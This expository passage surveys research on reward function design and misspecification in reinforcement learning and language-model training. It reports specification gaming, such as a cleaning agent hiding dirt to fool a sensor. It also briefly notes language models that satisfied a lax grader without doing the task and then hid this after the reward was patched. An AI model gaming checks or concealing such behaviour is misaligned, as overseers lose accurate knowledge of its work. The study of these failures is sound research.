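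A common mistake was to rate how good each situation is and use the ratings as rewards. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both. With these rewards, the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns about 0.3 per step. An agent that leaves for food becomes thirsty after ten steps on average. If the food is in the opposite corner of the smaller grid, the walk back to the water takes nine steps at about −1 each. Only 30 per cent of participants remarked on how rewards add up over time. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants added something to it.

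Booth and colleagues also report that 68 per cent of the experts overfitted their reward function to their algorithm. That is 15 of the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward function and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. Participants counted as overfitting if they had discarded a reward function that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant submitted a reward function that scored 1,031 with DDQN, after discarding one that scored 138,092. The comparison left out the algorithm and settings that each participant had chosen, so it shows that experts often discard reward functions that would have worked well with another learner, but it doesn't show that the ones they kept were better with their own.

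### Training a second agent on a learned reward

When software learns a reward function from human comparisons, an agent usually trains alongside it, and researchers judge the reward function by how well that agent behaves. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, 2023) tested whether the finished reward function could also train a new agent from scratch. They simulated the human comparisons from a known true reward, so they could score both agents by that reward.

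In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied the first agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. The longer the first agent had trained, the better it ran and the worse the new agents ran. They suggest that a good runner supplies mostly examples of good running, so the reward function is learned from too few examples of the clumsy movements with which every new agent begins.

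If they are right, the learning path is at fault, and a new agent that started from the first one's policy would do well. Alternatively, the learned reward function may give its highest scores to some odd movement that the first agent never tried. Scoring both agents under the learned reward would distinguish these explanations, because the new agent would score higher in the second case.

A smaller experiment avoids this doubt because McKinney and colleagues computed the new agent's policy directly instead of training it. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. Some of the computed policies still earned almost no true reward. The first agent had spent most of its time in the inner room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer one, and the neural network had assigned high rewards to places there by accident. Averaging five networks removed the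 failures, because the networks rarely made the same error. Averaging made little difference to the first agent, so testing only that agent would not have revealed the benefit.

Later results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to correct reward functions, then retrained agents on them with new seeds. These agents were near-optimal in traffic, insulin and pandemic simulators. In the insulin simulator, however, performance deteriorated when the new agents trained for many more steps than were used during the correction. The paper recommends keeping the number of steps the same, which would make the training budget part of the specification.

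A learned reward function can also be badly wrong without doing harm. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes one that matched the true reward in the grid world where it was learned but gave very different values in a second grid world. Agents trained on the true and learned rewards still earned almost identical returns in both. The paper attributes this to luck. If the grid had contained an object that destroyed goals, the learned reward would have given the agent an incentive to go to it.

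### When the agent gives up or takes the easy way

Robot designers usually penalise collisions, and a penalty that is too high can make a robot avoid contact altogether. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) sharply raised the penalty in a simulated task where a robot arm has to press a button on a box. With DOMiNO, an algorithm that trains several different policies at once, the arm stopped touching the button and its return fell to nearly zero.

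The delivery robot also stays put when $c = 3$, because doing nothing is then optimal, but that doesn't explain the arm's behaviour. Braun and colleagues trained a second learner on the same high penalty, after an evolutionary search had supplied examples of whole movements that earned a high reward. All its policies pressed the button, and although the higher penalty reduced their return, it was still far above zero, so doing nothing was not optimal. DOMiNO had failed to get beyond the early, clumsy attempts that cause collisions. The two learners differed in more than their starting point, but a single policy that beats doing nothing is enough to show that doing nothing isn't optimal.

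In the same task, even with the ordinary penalty, a learner that explored by adding random noise to its network's parameters hit the box so often that its final policies also tended to leave the button alone. A designer who saw only an idle arm therefore couldn't tell whether to lower the penalty or change how the arm explores.

Two very different policies can also earn almost the same training reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a cleaning agent that can carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it, and a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that hid the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor, and one that removed it scored 23.9. An agent trained on the sensor's count hid dirt and delivered none to the bin.

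Osei points out that hiding takes a single action, which random exploration soon discovers, while delivery takes a long chain of actions. But the optimal policy also favours hiding. An agent that hides dirt can go straight to the next dirty cell without a trip to the bin, so its rewards arrive no later and usually sooner, and a discount of 0.95 makes earlier rewards worth more. Since the reward and the learning process both favour hiding, the agent's behaviour can't show which mattered more.

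Osei tried to fix this by adding a penalty of 2 for each hidden cell and for dirt still in the agent's hands at the end, which outweighs the sensor reward of 1. The agent also learned from recorded examples of honest cleaning, and it then hid nothing and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the recorded examples in the agent's memory, and its true performance fell back towards that of the agent without the penalty. Correcting the reward function wasn't enough for this learner. The experiment used a single fixed layout, so it provides little evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

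### One change of reward, two learners

A simulated robot swarm provides the clearest case of learners responding differently to the same change in reward. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026), between 4 and 36 small robots collect pucks and learn which way to turn when they are about to collide. The standard reward estimates a robot's contribution to the whole swarm, including the time other robots lose to its collisions. Shtossel and Kaminka replaced it with a selfish reward, equal to the robot's own time free for collecting minus the time it spends avoiding collisions.

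They compared two ways of learning, with 20 seeds for each setting in three arenas. The first treats every combination of readings from the robot's eight sensors as a separate state, giving 256 states. This method collected far fewer pucks with the selfish reward. The second gives each sensor its own small learner with two states, clear or blocked, and combines the learners' eight recommendations. It performed about as well with the selfish reward as without it.

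Shtossel and Kaminka have no explanation for this robustness. One possible reason is that a sensor that detects nothing always recommends its own direction, and only the recommendations of blocked sensors depend on learning. When one neighbour is close, seven of the eight recommendations are therefore fixed in advance. With so little influence on behaviour, a bad reward can't do much harm and a good one can't help much. In the first arena, with many robots and the standard reward, the 256-state learner collected more pucks than this one.

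The 256-state learner may have done badly for either of two reasons, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. It may have learned to earn a high selfish reward at the swarm's expense, in which case changing the reward changed the optimal behaviour. Or the selfish reward may have been harder to learn from. Comparing the selfish returns of robots trained on each reward would help to separate these explanations, although in a swarm each robot's best policy also depends on what the others do.

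### When nobody can run the policy

All these tests rely on a simulator, where a bad policy harms no one. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) had only hospital records, from 7,956 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their agent learned to choose among 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers varied five design choices: whether the agent knew which treatments the patient had already received, whether it decided every hour or every four hours, the reward function, the type of network summarising the patient's history, and the random seed.

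The learned treatment policy was sensitive to all five. In some cases the right choice was clear, since a sensible decision requires knowing the earlier treatments. In others, Lu and colleagues found no physiological explanation. Because the policy is sensitive to the seed, a single run is also a poor guide to the effect of the reward.

They argue that a robust algorithm should learn broadly similar policies from a short-term reward and a long-term one, but this holds only if the two rewards have similar optimal policies. The short-term reward was the hourly fall in the predicted log-odds that the patient would die within 30 days. Without discounting, these falls add up to the total fall between the first and last hours, so the reward reflects more than immediate changes, but it depends entirely on the prediction being right. The long-term reward combined survival time with a score for organ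 failure at the end of the stay. The designer might be right to want different policies for the two rewards. Deciding would require the return of each policy under each reward, but records of what doctors did give only a rough estimate of a policy's return when the policy recommends something else.

### What belongs to the reward and what to the pair

The regret of the optimal policy is set by the reward function, the environment and the discount, so a better learner cannot reduce it. Whether an agent finds that policy, and how long it takes, depends on both the reward function and the learner. A claim that a reward function is safe or robust is therefore incomplete without the algorithm, its settings and the training budget.

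A mapper can draw a separate map for each learner. Write $L(R)$ for the policy that learner $L$ produces from the training reward $R$, which varies with the seed. The learner's own near-optimal reward set is

$$\mathcal{N}^L_\varepsilon(R^*) = \{R \in \mathcal{R} : \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Reg}_{R^*}(L(R))\right] \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The average is over seeds, so a designer who can't tolerate an occasional bad run should use the worst result or a high percentile instead of the average.

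The two maps can disagree in either direction. A pit reward of 5 is in the exact set but not in the set for the Q-learning agents, and better exploration could fix that without changing the reward. The vase penalty of 2 is in the clumsy robot's set but not in the exact one. This second disagreement is more dangerous, because the reward function works only while the robot stays clumsy. Before replacing an agent with a stronger one, a designer can look for such cases by retraining on the same reward function with larger networks, finer control and longer runs.

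## How sensitive language models are to the rewards they are trained on

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used earlier, each token is an action, and the state is the text so far, including the user's prompt. The model is the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The transition function just adds the chosen token to the end of the text. Xu's results are about ties, and he uses this framing to apply those results to language models.

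Developers mostly use two kinds of reward. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution, and is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other kind is a score from a reward model, a second neural network typically trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

Verifiable rewards give the same score to huge numbers of different answers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different answers of 100 tokens. A model asked for 17 × 6 earns the same reward for "102", for "The answer is 102" and for two pages of working that end in 102. Choices of token also tie, starting with the first, because a token's optimal value depends only on the best answer that could still follow it. Even a token that begins a wrong answer has an optimal value of 1 if there is room left to correct the mistake.

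This is exactly true only when later rewards are not discounted. Xu's theorems require a discount factor below 1, which makes a short correct answer worth slightly more than a long one. Only correct answers of the same length then tie exactly.

### How the base model breaks ties

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a base model that has already learned to write. Developers often subtract a penalty for departing from it, so that the model doesn't lose what it knows. The penalty is a multiple $\beta$ of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$, the model then maximises

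$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. For any two answers, this means

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

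If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the model keeps the base model's proportions. Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker that favours the optimal policy closest to the base model. As $\beta$ approaches 0, that policy gives only the answers with the highest reward, in the same proportions as before training.

The formula also shows that a small change in the reward can upset those proportions. Suppose the base model writes three short correct answers for every seven long ones, and the developer adds a small bonus for short ones. The table gives the share of correct answers that are short under the optimal policy.

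| Bonus for a short answer | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.001 | 30.2% | 32.1% | 53.8% |
| 0.01 | 32.1% | 53.8% | Almost 100% |

The policy changes smoothly with the reward, as it does with an entropy bonus. But at $\beta = 0.001$ the change is so steep that a bonus equal to one per cent of the reward for a correct answer removes nearly all the long answers. A training run that stops early will make only part of this change.

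### Incomplete rewards and small bonuses

Xu traces many complaints about language models to rewards that leave something out. If a user asks for a two-sentence answer but the reward depends only on the final number, a longer answer scores the same as one within the limit. Likewise, a model can guess a result and then write an argument that played no part in finding it. Xu proposes adding a small tie-breaking reward, such as a bonus for the right format.

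Xu's main evidence for the first half of this account comes from Fu and colleagues, who in 2025 tested models on maths problems with added instructions, such as ones about format and length. They compared four Qwen base models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The figures, which Xu reproduces, are percentages.

| Model | Correct answers | Answers that follow every instruction | Average share of instructions followed |
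|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.21 → 14.58 | 10.00 → 9.52 | 27.26 → 23.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.59 → 28.39 | 15.95 → 10.48 | 33.13 → 27.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.91 → 24.88 | 9.28 → 8.33 | 23.33 → 21.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.68 → 32.61 | 9.76 → 7.85 | 23.53 → 22.62 |

All four models became more accurate and less obedient, although three of them lost less than two points on the strict measure of obedience. The lack of a reward for obedience explains why training didn't prevent the fall, but not what caused it. If obedient and disobedient answers earned the same reward, training wouldn't favour either. The fall in all four models suggests that accuracy and obedience conflict, perhaps because longer reasoning improves accuracy but breaks length limits. In that case the answers don't earn equal rewards, and a tiny bonus for obedience wouldn't restore it.

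For the second half of the account, Xu turns to a 2025 study by Aggarwal and Welleck, who put a target length in the prompt and trained a model on the reward

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,\lvert n_{\text{target}} - n\rvert,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning. The model learned to keep close to the requested length. At every length tested, it was more accurate than a baseline that enforced a hard limit on tokens, and it outperformed its own base model while using fewer tokens.

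The length term is much stronger than the tie-breaker Xu calls it. It applies to every token, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and missing it by 3,400 lowers the reward by more than a correct answer adds. If running 1,000 tokens over the target raised the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 70 per cent, the expected reward would rise by 0.2 for accuracy but fall by 0.3 for length, so the model should stop at the target and accept more mistakes. The weight looks negligible only because it is per token, just as the error of 0.28 that kept the delivery robot at the start was per step. The study is good evidence that a designed penalty can control length, but it doesn't show that a tiny change in reward can have a large effect.

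Xu also cites models that learned to satisfy a lax grader without doing the task, and models that hid this behaviour better after developers patched the reward. He concedes that nobody knows how large the patch was but argues that the direction of a change matters more than its size. This makes his account hard to refute, because almost any shift in behaviour after almost any change of reward would fit it.

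### Changing one reward model out of three

Xu also ran an experiment of his own. He started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters that takes images as well as text. The training prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), and each class had its own reward model. He trained three versions:

- Model 1 used the original reward models and prompts.
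- Model 2 used the same prompts but a slightly modified safety reward model.
- Model 3 used the original reward models, but without about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

Xu then compared the versions on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training data. He reports large shifts in performance between Models 1 and 2 and between Models 1 and 3.

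This is closer to a real test than reinterpreting other people's results, but Xu doesn't measure how much the modification changed the safety scores, so "slight" is his own description. He also trained only one model per condition, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the reward from ordinary variation between runs. But he says that two software frameworks gave similar training curves and final performance, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Model 3 is evidence of a different kind of sensitivity, because its training data changed while its reward models stayed the same.

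The breadth of the shift is also hard to explain with the theory. A model can only add to the text, so if it starts from one prompt it can never reach a state that belongs to another. Changing the reward for safety prompts therefore can't change the optimal answers to human-value prompts. Xu addresses this by assuming that the model effectively optimises a weighted average of all three rewards, with weights that depend on the text. A simpler explanation is that the same parameters produce every answer, so training that changes the answers to one kind of prompt also changes the answers to others. The shift would then depend on the learner as much as on the reward.

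The training settings point to another possible cause. For each prompt the model wrote eight answers, and the algorithm normalised their rewards within the group. In the usual version of this method, it subtracts the group's average reward $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If four answers in a group of eight are right and earn 1 while four are wrong and earn 0, the normalised scores are $+1$ and $-1$. If all eight are equally good but a reward model gives four of them 0.51 and the rest 0.50, the normalised scores are again $+1$ and $-1$, so a meaningless difference pushes the model as hard as the difference between right and wrong. If the group also contained wrong answers that earned 0, the same gap of 0.01 would barely affect the normalised scores. Training may therefore become more sensitive to trivial differences as it succeeds,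 because more groups contain only good answers.

Xu acknowledges that his paper lacks systematic quantitative tests of his theory. He also notes that his theorems describe optimal policies, while real training is noisy, and the noise can move a model between behaviours that earn equal reward. A more decisive experiment would change a single reward weight in small steps and train several models at each step. If the theory is right about trained models, behaviour should jump at some steps by more than it varies between models trained with the same weight.

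### A large change with little effect

In *MiniOpt*, Zhao, Di and colleagues (2026) changed a reward by known amounts. They trained small language models to turn a problem in words, such as how much of each product a factory should make, into a mathematical model and a program that solves it. An answer with the right layout earned 1 point, plus up to 1 more for including all five parts of the mathematical model. The rest of the reward depended on what happened when the program ran. They compared three settings for this last part, using a language model with 3 billion parameters.

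| Setting | Correct result | Wrong result | Program fails | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −1.5 | −2 | 59.65% |
| First alternative | 2 | 0 | −1 | 59.36% |
| Second alternative | 1 | −1 | −1 | 57.40% |

The first alternative raises the reward for a wrong result by 1.5, far more than a tie-breaker would, yet accuracy barely changed. This would be expected from an exact map, because all three settings give their highest total to a correct program with the right layout. The best answer to any problem the model can solve is therefore the same under all three.

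The second alternative did worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its giving a wrong result the same reward as a failed program, so a struggling model gets no extra reward for writing a program that runs until the result is also correct. Their explanation is plausible because the optimal policy can't be at fault. If the chance of a correct result is $p$, the average reward is $2p - 1$, so maximising it also maximises accuracy, as long as the layout rules don't interfere.

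The original setting tracks accuracy less closely than the second alternative does. For example, it gives a reward of 0 to a program that is correct half the time and otherwise crashes, and a higher reward of 0.075 to one that always runs but is correct only 45 per cent of the time. The lower accuracy under the second alternative must therefore come from the learning process or from chance.

Chance could plausibly explain the 0.29-point gap between the first two settings. The average gives equal weight to eight benchmarks, and the smallest has only 18 problems, so one extra correct answer there raises the average by 0.69 points. The paper also gives only one accuracy figure for each setting. Accuracy on a single benchmark can change more than the average does. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, average accuracy fell by 1.69 points, but accuracy on a difficult benchmark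 of 211 problems fell from 47.39 to 38.86 per cent.

The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its base model, doesn't explain the stability, because Zhao and colleagues removed it. But their standard recipe has only 70 steps of reinforcement learning, which may have been too few for the models to drift far apart. They also report accuracy rather than how the answers differ. Models with almost the same accuracy could still write quite different programs, and Xu's theorems are about that kind of difference.

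### Reward models that invent differences

A verifiable reward can give several answers the same score, so something else determines which of them the model favours. A reward model has the opposite fault of giving almost every answer a different score, even when the difference is meaningless. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models*.

One of their examples is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, so their names are equally good answers. The popular reward model Skywork scores Strýcová at −1.7 and Hsieh at −8.2. It scores Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3, lower than the −18.8 it gives Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year.

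Benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, and the best models agree with human annotators 94 per cent of the time on one widely used benchmark. Viswanathan and colleagues propose measuring discriminative ability and specificity separately. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers gets the higher score, and specificity is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score. Both measures ignore score gaps smaller than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points, the Skywork reward model has a discriminative ability of 83.3 per cent on the Wimbledon question but a specificity of 25 per cent.

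A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability, always scoring better answers higher, yet have no specificity because it almost never scores equally good answers the same. Suppose answers come in whole-number grades of quality, and the score is the grade plus an error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A better answer then always scores higher, but two equally good answers practically never get the same score. Treating scores less than $\epsilon$ apart as equal, where $\epsilon$ is a fraction of a grade, raises specificity to $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$ but lowers discriminative ability between neighbouring grades to $1 - \epsilon^2/2$. The average of the two peaks at 5/6, when $\epsilon = 2/3$.

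Discretisation avoids this trade-off. If there are only two grades, a threshold halfway between them turns every score into 0 or 1 and makes both measures perfect. In practice nobody knows where the thresholds should be, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each answer. They run the model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, measure how much the scores vary, and use this variation to cluster the answers. The method needs no further training of the reward model.

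One test of clustering reward scores combined a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style. Models trained on the raw mixture overdid the style and followed instructions less well, while models trained on the clustered scores maintained their performance at following instructions. A more realistic test used popular reward models and measured instruction-following and mathematics. Training on clustered scores never gave significantly worse results than training on raw ones, and often gave much better results.

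The theory assumes that errors are smaller than the steps between grades, which isn't always true. No threshold can separate the right names from the wrong ones in Skywork's Wimbledon scores, because Sock's score is higher than Farah's. A threshold also creates a boundary where a tiny error in the score moves an answer a whole step. Clustering restores the tie between equally good answers, so which one the model gives still depends on the base model's tendencies or on noise in training.

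### Training on many reward functions at once

Sometimes a developer wants the model to give a variety of good answers instead of settling on one. A single reward function can't require this, because at least one of its optimal policies is always deterministic. Adding an entropy bonus gives some probability to every possible answer, including terrible ones.

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single reward function with a probability distribution $\rho$ over many. The model writes $n$ answers to each prompt, and each reward function counts only the one it scores highest:

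$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\left[\max_i R(x,y_i)\right].$$

Suppose 60 per cent of users want a short summary and 40 per cent want a long one, and a summary earns 1 if it suits the user and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training on the average reward makes every summary short. With $n = 2$, a model that always writes short summaries earns 0.6, because the second attempt never helps. A model that writes short ones 60 per cent of the time earns 0.76, the highest possible. This mixture matches the split among users without anyone choosing a measure of diversity.

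GX-Chen and colleagues prove that when $m$ equally likely reward functions each accept a single, different answer, the only optimal policy for any $n$ of at least 2 gives each of those answers with probability $1/m$. The choice of $n$ still affects how easily training finds this policy, because it determines the objective's curvature, or how sharply it falls on either side of the optimum. With ten reward functions, their formula gives a curvature of 2 for $n = 2$, about 57 for $n = 20$ and 0.3 for $n = 100$. They recommend keeping $n$ below $2m$.

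They also report good results on reasoning tasks with language models, and say that their method produces variety without lowering expected reward. They prove this for the case where all the accepted answers have the same average reward, but it doesn't hold for the summaries. A user who sees only one summary gets a suitable one 52 per cent of the time from the mixture, compared with 60 per cent from the model that always writes short ones.

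The difference matters more when a mistake is permanent. Suppose the delivery robot's designer thinks vase penalties of 2 and 5 are equally likely to be right. Under the average penalty of 3.5, the robot always takes the detour. Under the new objective with $n = 2$, it takes the shortcut 16 per cent of the time, because the objective assumes that a second attempt would make up for a bad first one. But the robot makes only one trip and can't undo breaking a vase, whereas a user can ignore the worse of two summaries.

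## Choosing a reward function that tolerates error

A designer who knows which reward functions lead to near-optimal behaviour can train on one that tolerates error, instead of on her best guess at the intended reward. The reward function she picks should still lead to good behaviour if that guess is somewhat wrong. If she can't narrow the guess down enough to find one, she can plan for a range of rewards or collect more evidence.

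### Keeping away from the boundary

The margin of a reward function is its distance from the nearest boundary of its optimality region. At $w = 5$, $c = 0.5$ the robot takes the detour, and this region has two boundaries. If both penalties are plotted on the same scale, the distance to the boundary with the shortcut, $w = 1.71 + 1.539c$, is

$$\frac{5 - 1.71 - 1.539 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{1 + 1.539^2}} = 1.37.$$

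The boundary with staying put, at $c = 2.12$, is 1.62 away. The nearest point where behaviour changes is $c = 1.65$, $w = 4.25$, so the margin is 1.37.

The designer can widen the margin by training on a reward she knows to be slightly wrong. Raising $w$ to 5.45 increases the margin to 1.62, and the detour is still optimal. Raising $w$ further doesn't help, because staying put is then the nearest alternative.

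The margin also depends on how we measure errors. If we add the absolute errors in $w$ and $c$, the margin at $w = 5$ is 1.62 and the nearest alternative is staying put. If every entry of the reward table can be wrong, an error of about 0.28 in each is enough to keep the robot at the start.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* uses margins to protect a computer network with decoys. An attacker maximises its own reward, and a defender with a fixed budget can make decoys look valuable and earns a payoff when the attacker reaches one. The standard way to divide the budget assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, and the defender can do much worse if it doesn't. In one small grid, the attacker can go to a target worth 3, or pass a decoy on the way to a target worth 2. With a budget of 1, the defender can at best make both routes worth 3, and the attacker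 may still avoid the decoy. With a budget above 1, the defender can make the decoy route strictly better.

The paper proves that, in general, an optimal allocation with a positive margin, which it calls an optimal interior-point allocation, exists exactly when the defender can get her best payoff without spending the whole budget. Raising every decoy by the same small amount adds a small multiple of the defender's reward to the attacker's reward. This breaks ties in her favour, for the same reason that moving a training reward in a straight line towards the intended reward never makes behaviour worse.

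An interior-point allocation gives the defender her best payoff however the attacker breaks ties. It also does so if the attacker misjudges the decoys' values, as long as the errors add up to less than the margin. If the attacker is imperfect and behaves as if it had an entropy bonus with temperature $\tau$, she still gets at least a share

$$1 - \frac{2\tau\log|A|}{b(1-\gamma)}$$

of that payoff, where $b$ is the gap in the attacker's return between its best deterministic policy and the best one that isn't optimal. This guarantee is weak. With four actions, a discount of 0.9 and a gap of 1, it promises 72 per cent at a temperature of 0.01 and nothing above 0.036.

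The paper tests the standard allocation and the largest-margin allocation in three simulated problems. The last two columns show the defender's payoff when the attacker chooses the action that is worst for her among those within a tiny tolerance of its own optimum.

| Problem | Best possible payoff | Standard allocation | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 grid | 0.433 | 0.398 | 0.433 |
| 10×10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 |
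| Network attack | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 |

In the network problem, the standard method used 1.2 of a budget of 4. The other method used all 4, and the extra 2.8 produced a margin of 1.33. In the 6×6 grid, the largest possible margin was only 0.087, so even the best allocation there tolerates little error. The attackers in these tests were computed policies, so the results don't show how well margins protect against learned or human behaviour.

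The guarantees also assume that the decoys reward exactly the behaviour the defender wants. Suppose she instead wants the attacker to pass through a particular cell, and two equally good routes lead to the only decoy, one through that cell and one around it. No decoy value can break this tie, even with a large margin. A positive margin in the full reward table rules out such ties, but the paper leaves open when a designer with limited control over the reward can achieve a positive margin.

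### Planning for a range of rewards

Sometimes the range of plausible rewards crosses a boundary, so no single policy is optimal for all of them. The designer can then keep the whole range $\mathcal{R}$ and choose the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ \text{Reg}_R(\pi).$$

This is the minimax regret criterion. Suppose the robot's designer is sure that $c = 0.5$ but knows only that $w$ is between 1 and 5. For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the reward, so the worst case is at $w = 1$ or $w = 5$.

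| Policy | Regret if $w = 1$ | Regret if $w = 5$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shortcut | 0 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| Always detour | 1.48 | 0 | 1.48 |
| Detour 63% of the time | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The best mixture makes the two ends equally bad. If $q$ is the probability of taking the detour, then $1.48q = 2.52(1-q)$, so $q = 0.63$.

In larger problems, a linear program finds the mixture. Oh and Kim describe a version by Regan and Boutilier that keeps a list of challenges, each consisting of a reward function $R_i$ and a policy $\pi_i$ that does well under it. The program chooses an occupancy measure $d$ to

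$$\text{minimise } \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle R_i, d^{\pi_i}\rangle - \langle R_i, d\rangle \le \delta \ \text{ for every challenge } i,$$

where $d$ must be an occupancy measure that some policy can produce. A second set of linear programs, one for each non-dominated policy, then looks for the challenge that gives the current solution the highest regret. If that regret is above $\delta$, the challenge joins the list and the process repeats.

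For the robot, the first challenge might be the detour at $w = 5$. Always taking the detour has no regret against this challenge. The search then finds a second challenge, the shortcut at $w = 1$, against which always taking the detour has a regret of 1.48. With both challenges on the list, the program returns the 63 per cent mixture, which has a regret of at most 0.93 against any challenge.

Each of these programs is easy to solve, but there may be enormously many non-dominated policies. Oh and Kim credit Xu and Mannor (2009) with proving that computing a minimax regret policy is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

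The cap of 0.93 is an average over the robot's coin toss. If the vase is worth 5, the robot breaks it on 37 per cent of trips and loses 2.52 each time. A designer whose robot makes only one trip may prefer the detour, which never loses more than 1.48. The detour is also optimal under the older maximin criterion, which maximises the worst return instead of minimising the worst regret, because the detour earns 5.57 whatever the vase is worth.

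The answer also depends on the ends of the range, which the designer has often thought about least. If the upper end is 9 instead of 5, the robot should take the detour 82 per cent of the time, and the cap rises to 1.21. The designer also has to deploy the mixture directly. No value of $w$ would train the robot to follow it reliably, because the mixture is optimal only at the tie, where every other mixture of the shortcut and the detour is optimal too.

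### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that an agent infer the range of plausible rewards from the reward function its designer wrote. The agent assumes that the designer chose that function because it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. It then judges how likely each possible intended reward is by how well that behaviour scores under it. In a new environment, the agent can plan cautiously, taking into account all the intended rewards that remain plausible.

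Suppose the designer wrote $w = 3$ while the four-move detour was open. The robot took the detour, which is the right choice for any true penalty above 2.48, so the evidence doesn't distinguish between 3 and, say, 8. If only the six-move detour is then left open, a robot that takes $w = 3$ literally breaks the vase, as before. A cautious robot takes the long way, because if the true penalty were 8, the shortcut would earn only 0.05, against 3.56 for the detour. This is the right decision for the intended penalty of 5. If the designer had really meant 3, the cautious robot would earn 1.49 less than the literal one.

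*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that inverse reward design assumes the written reward already leads to near-optimal behaviour. If the designer had written $w = 2$ by mistake, the robot would have broken the vase in the original environment, and inverse reward design would have treated this as evidence that she didn't mind.

### When the evidence fits many rewards

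Demonstrations and comparisons usually leave a whole feasible set of rewards that fit equally well, and most algorithms return an arbitrary member of it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that the choice should depend on what the reward is for. Let $d(R;R')$ be the error from using $R$ when the true reward is $R'$, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the feasible set. They choose the reward with the smallest worst-case error,

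$$\hat{R} \in \arg\min_{R}\ \max_{R'\in\mathcal{F}}\ d(R;R'),$$

which geometers call a Chebyshev centre of the set.

The centre can lie outside the feasible set. In their example, someone who is late drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50, and the task is to predict the driver's speed on a day without time pressure. Under one feasible reward the driver always likes to go fast, which predicts 100, and under the other the driver speeds only when late, which predicts 50. Choosing either one risks an error of 50, while a reward that predicts 75 can't be wrong by more than 25. That reward is certainly not the true one, but it has the smallest worst-case error. It is the right choice only if the worst case is what matters. A forecaster who thinks one explanation much more likely would do better on average with a prediction closer to the speed it implies.

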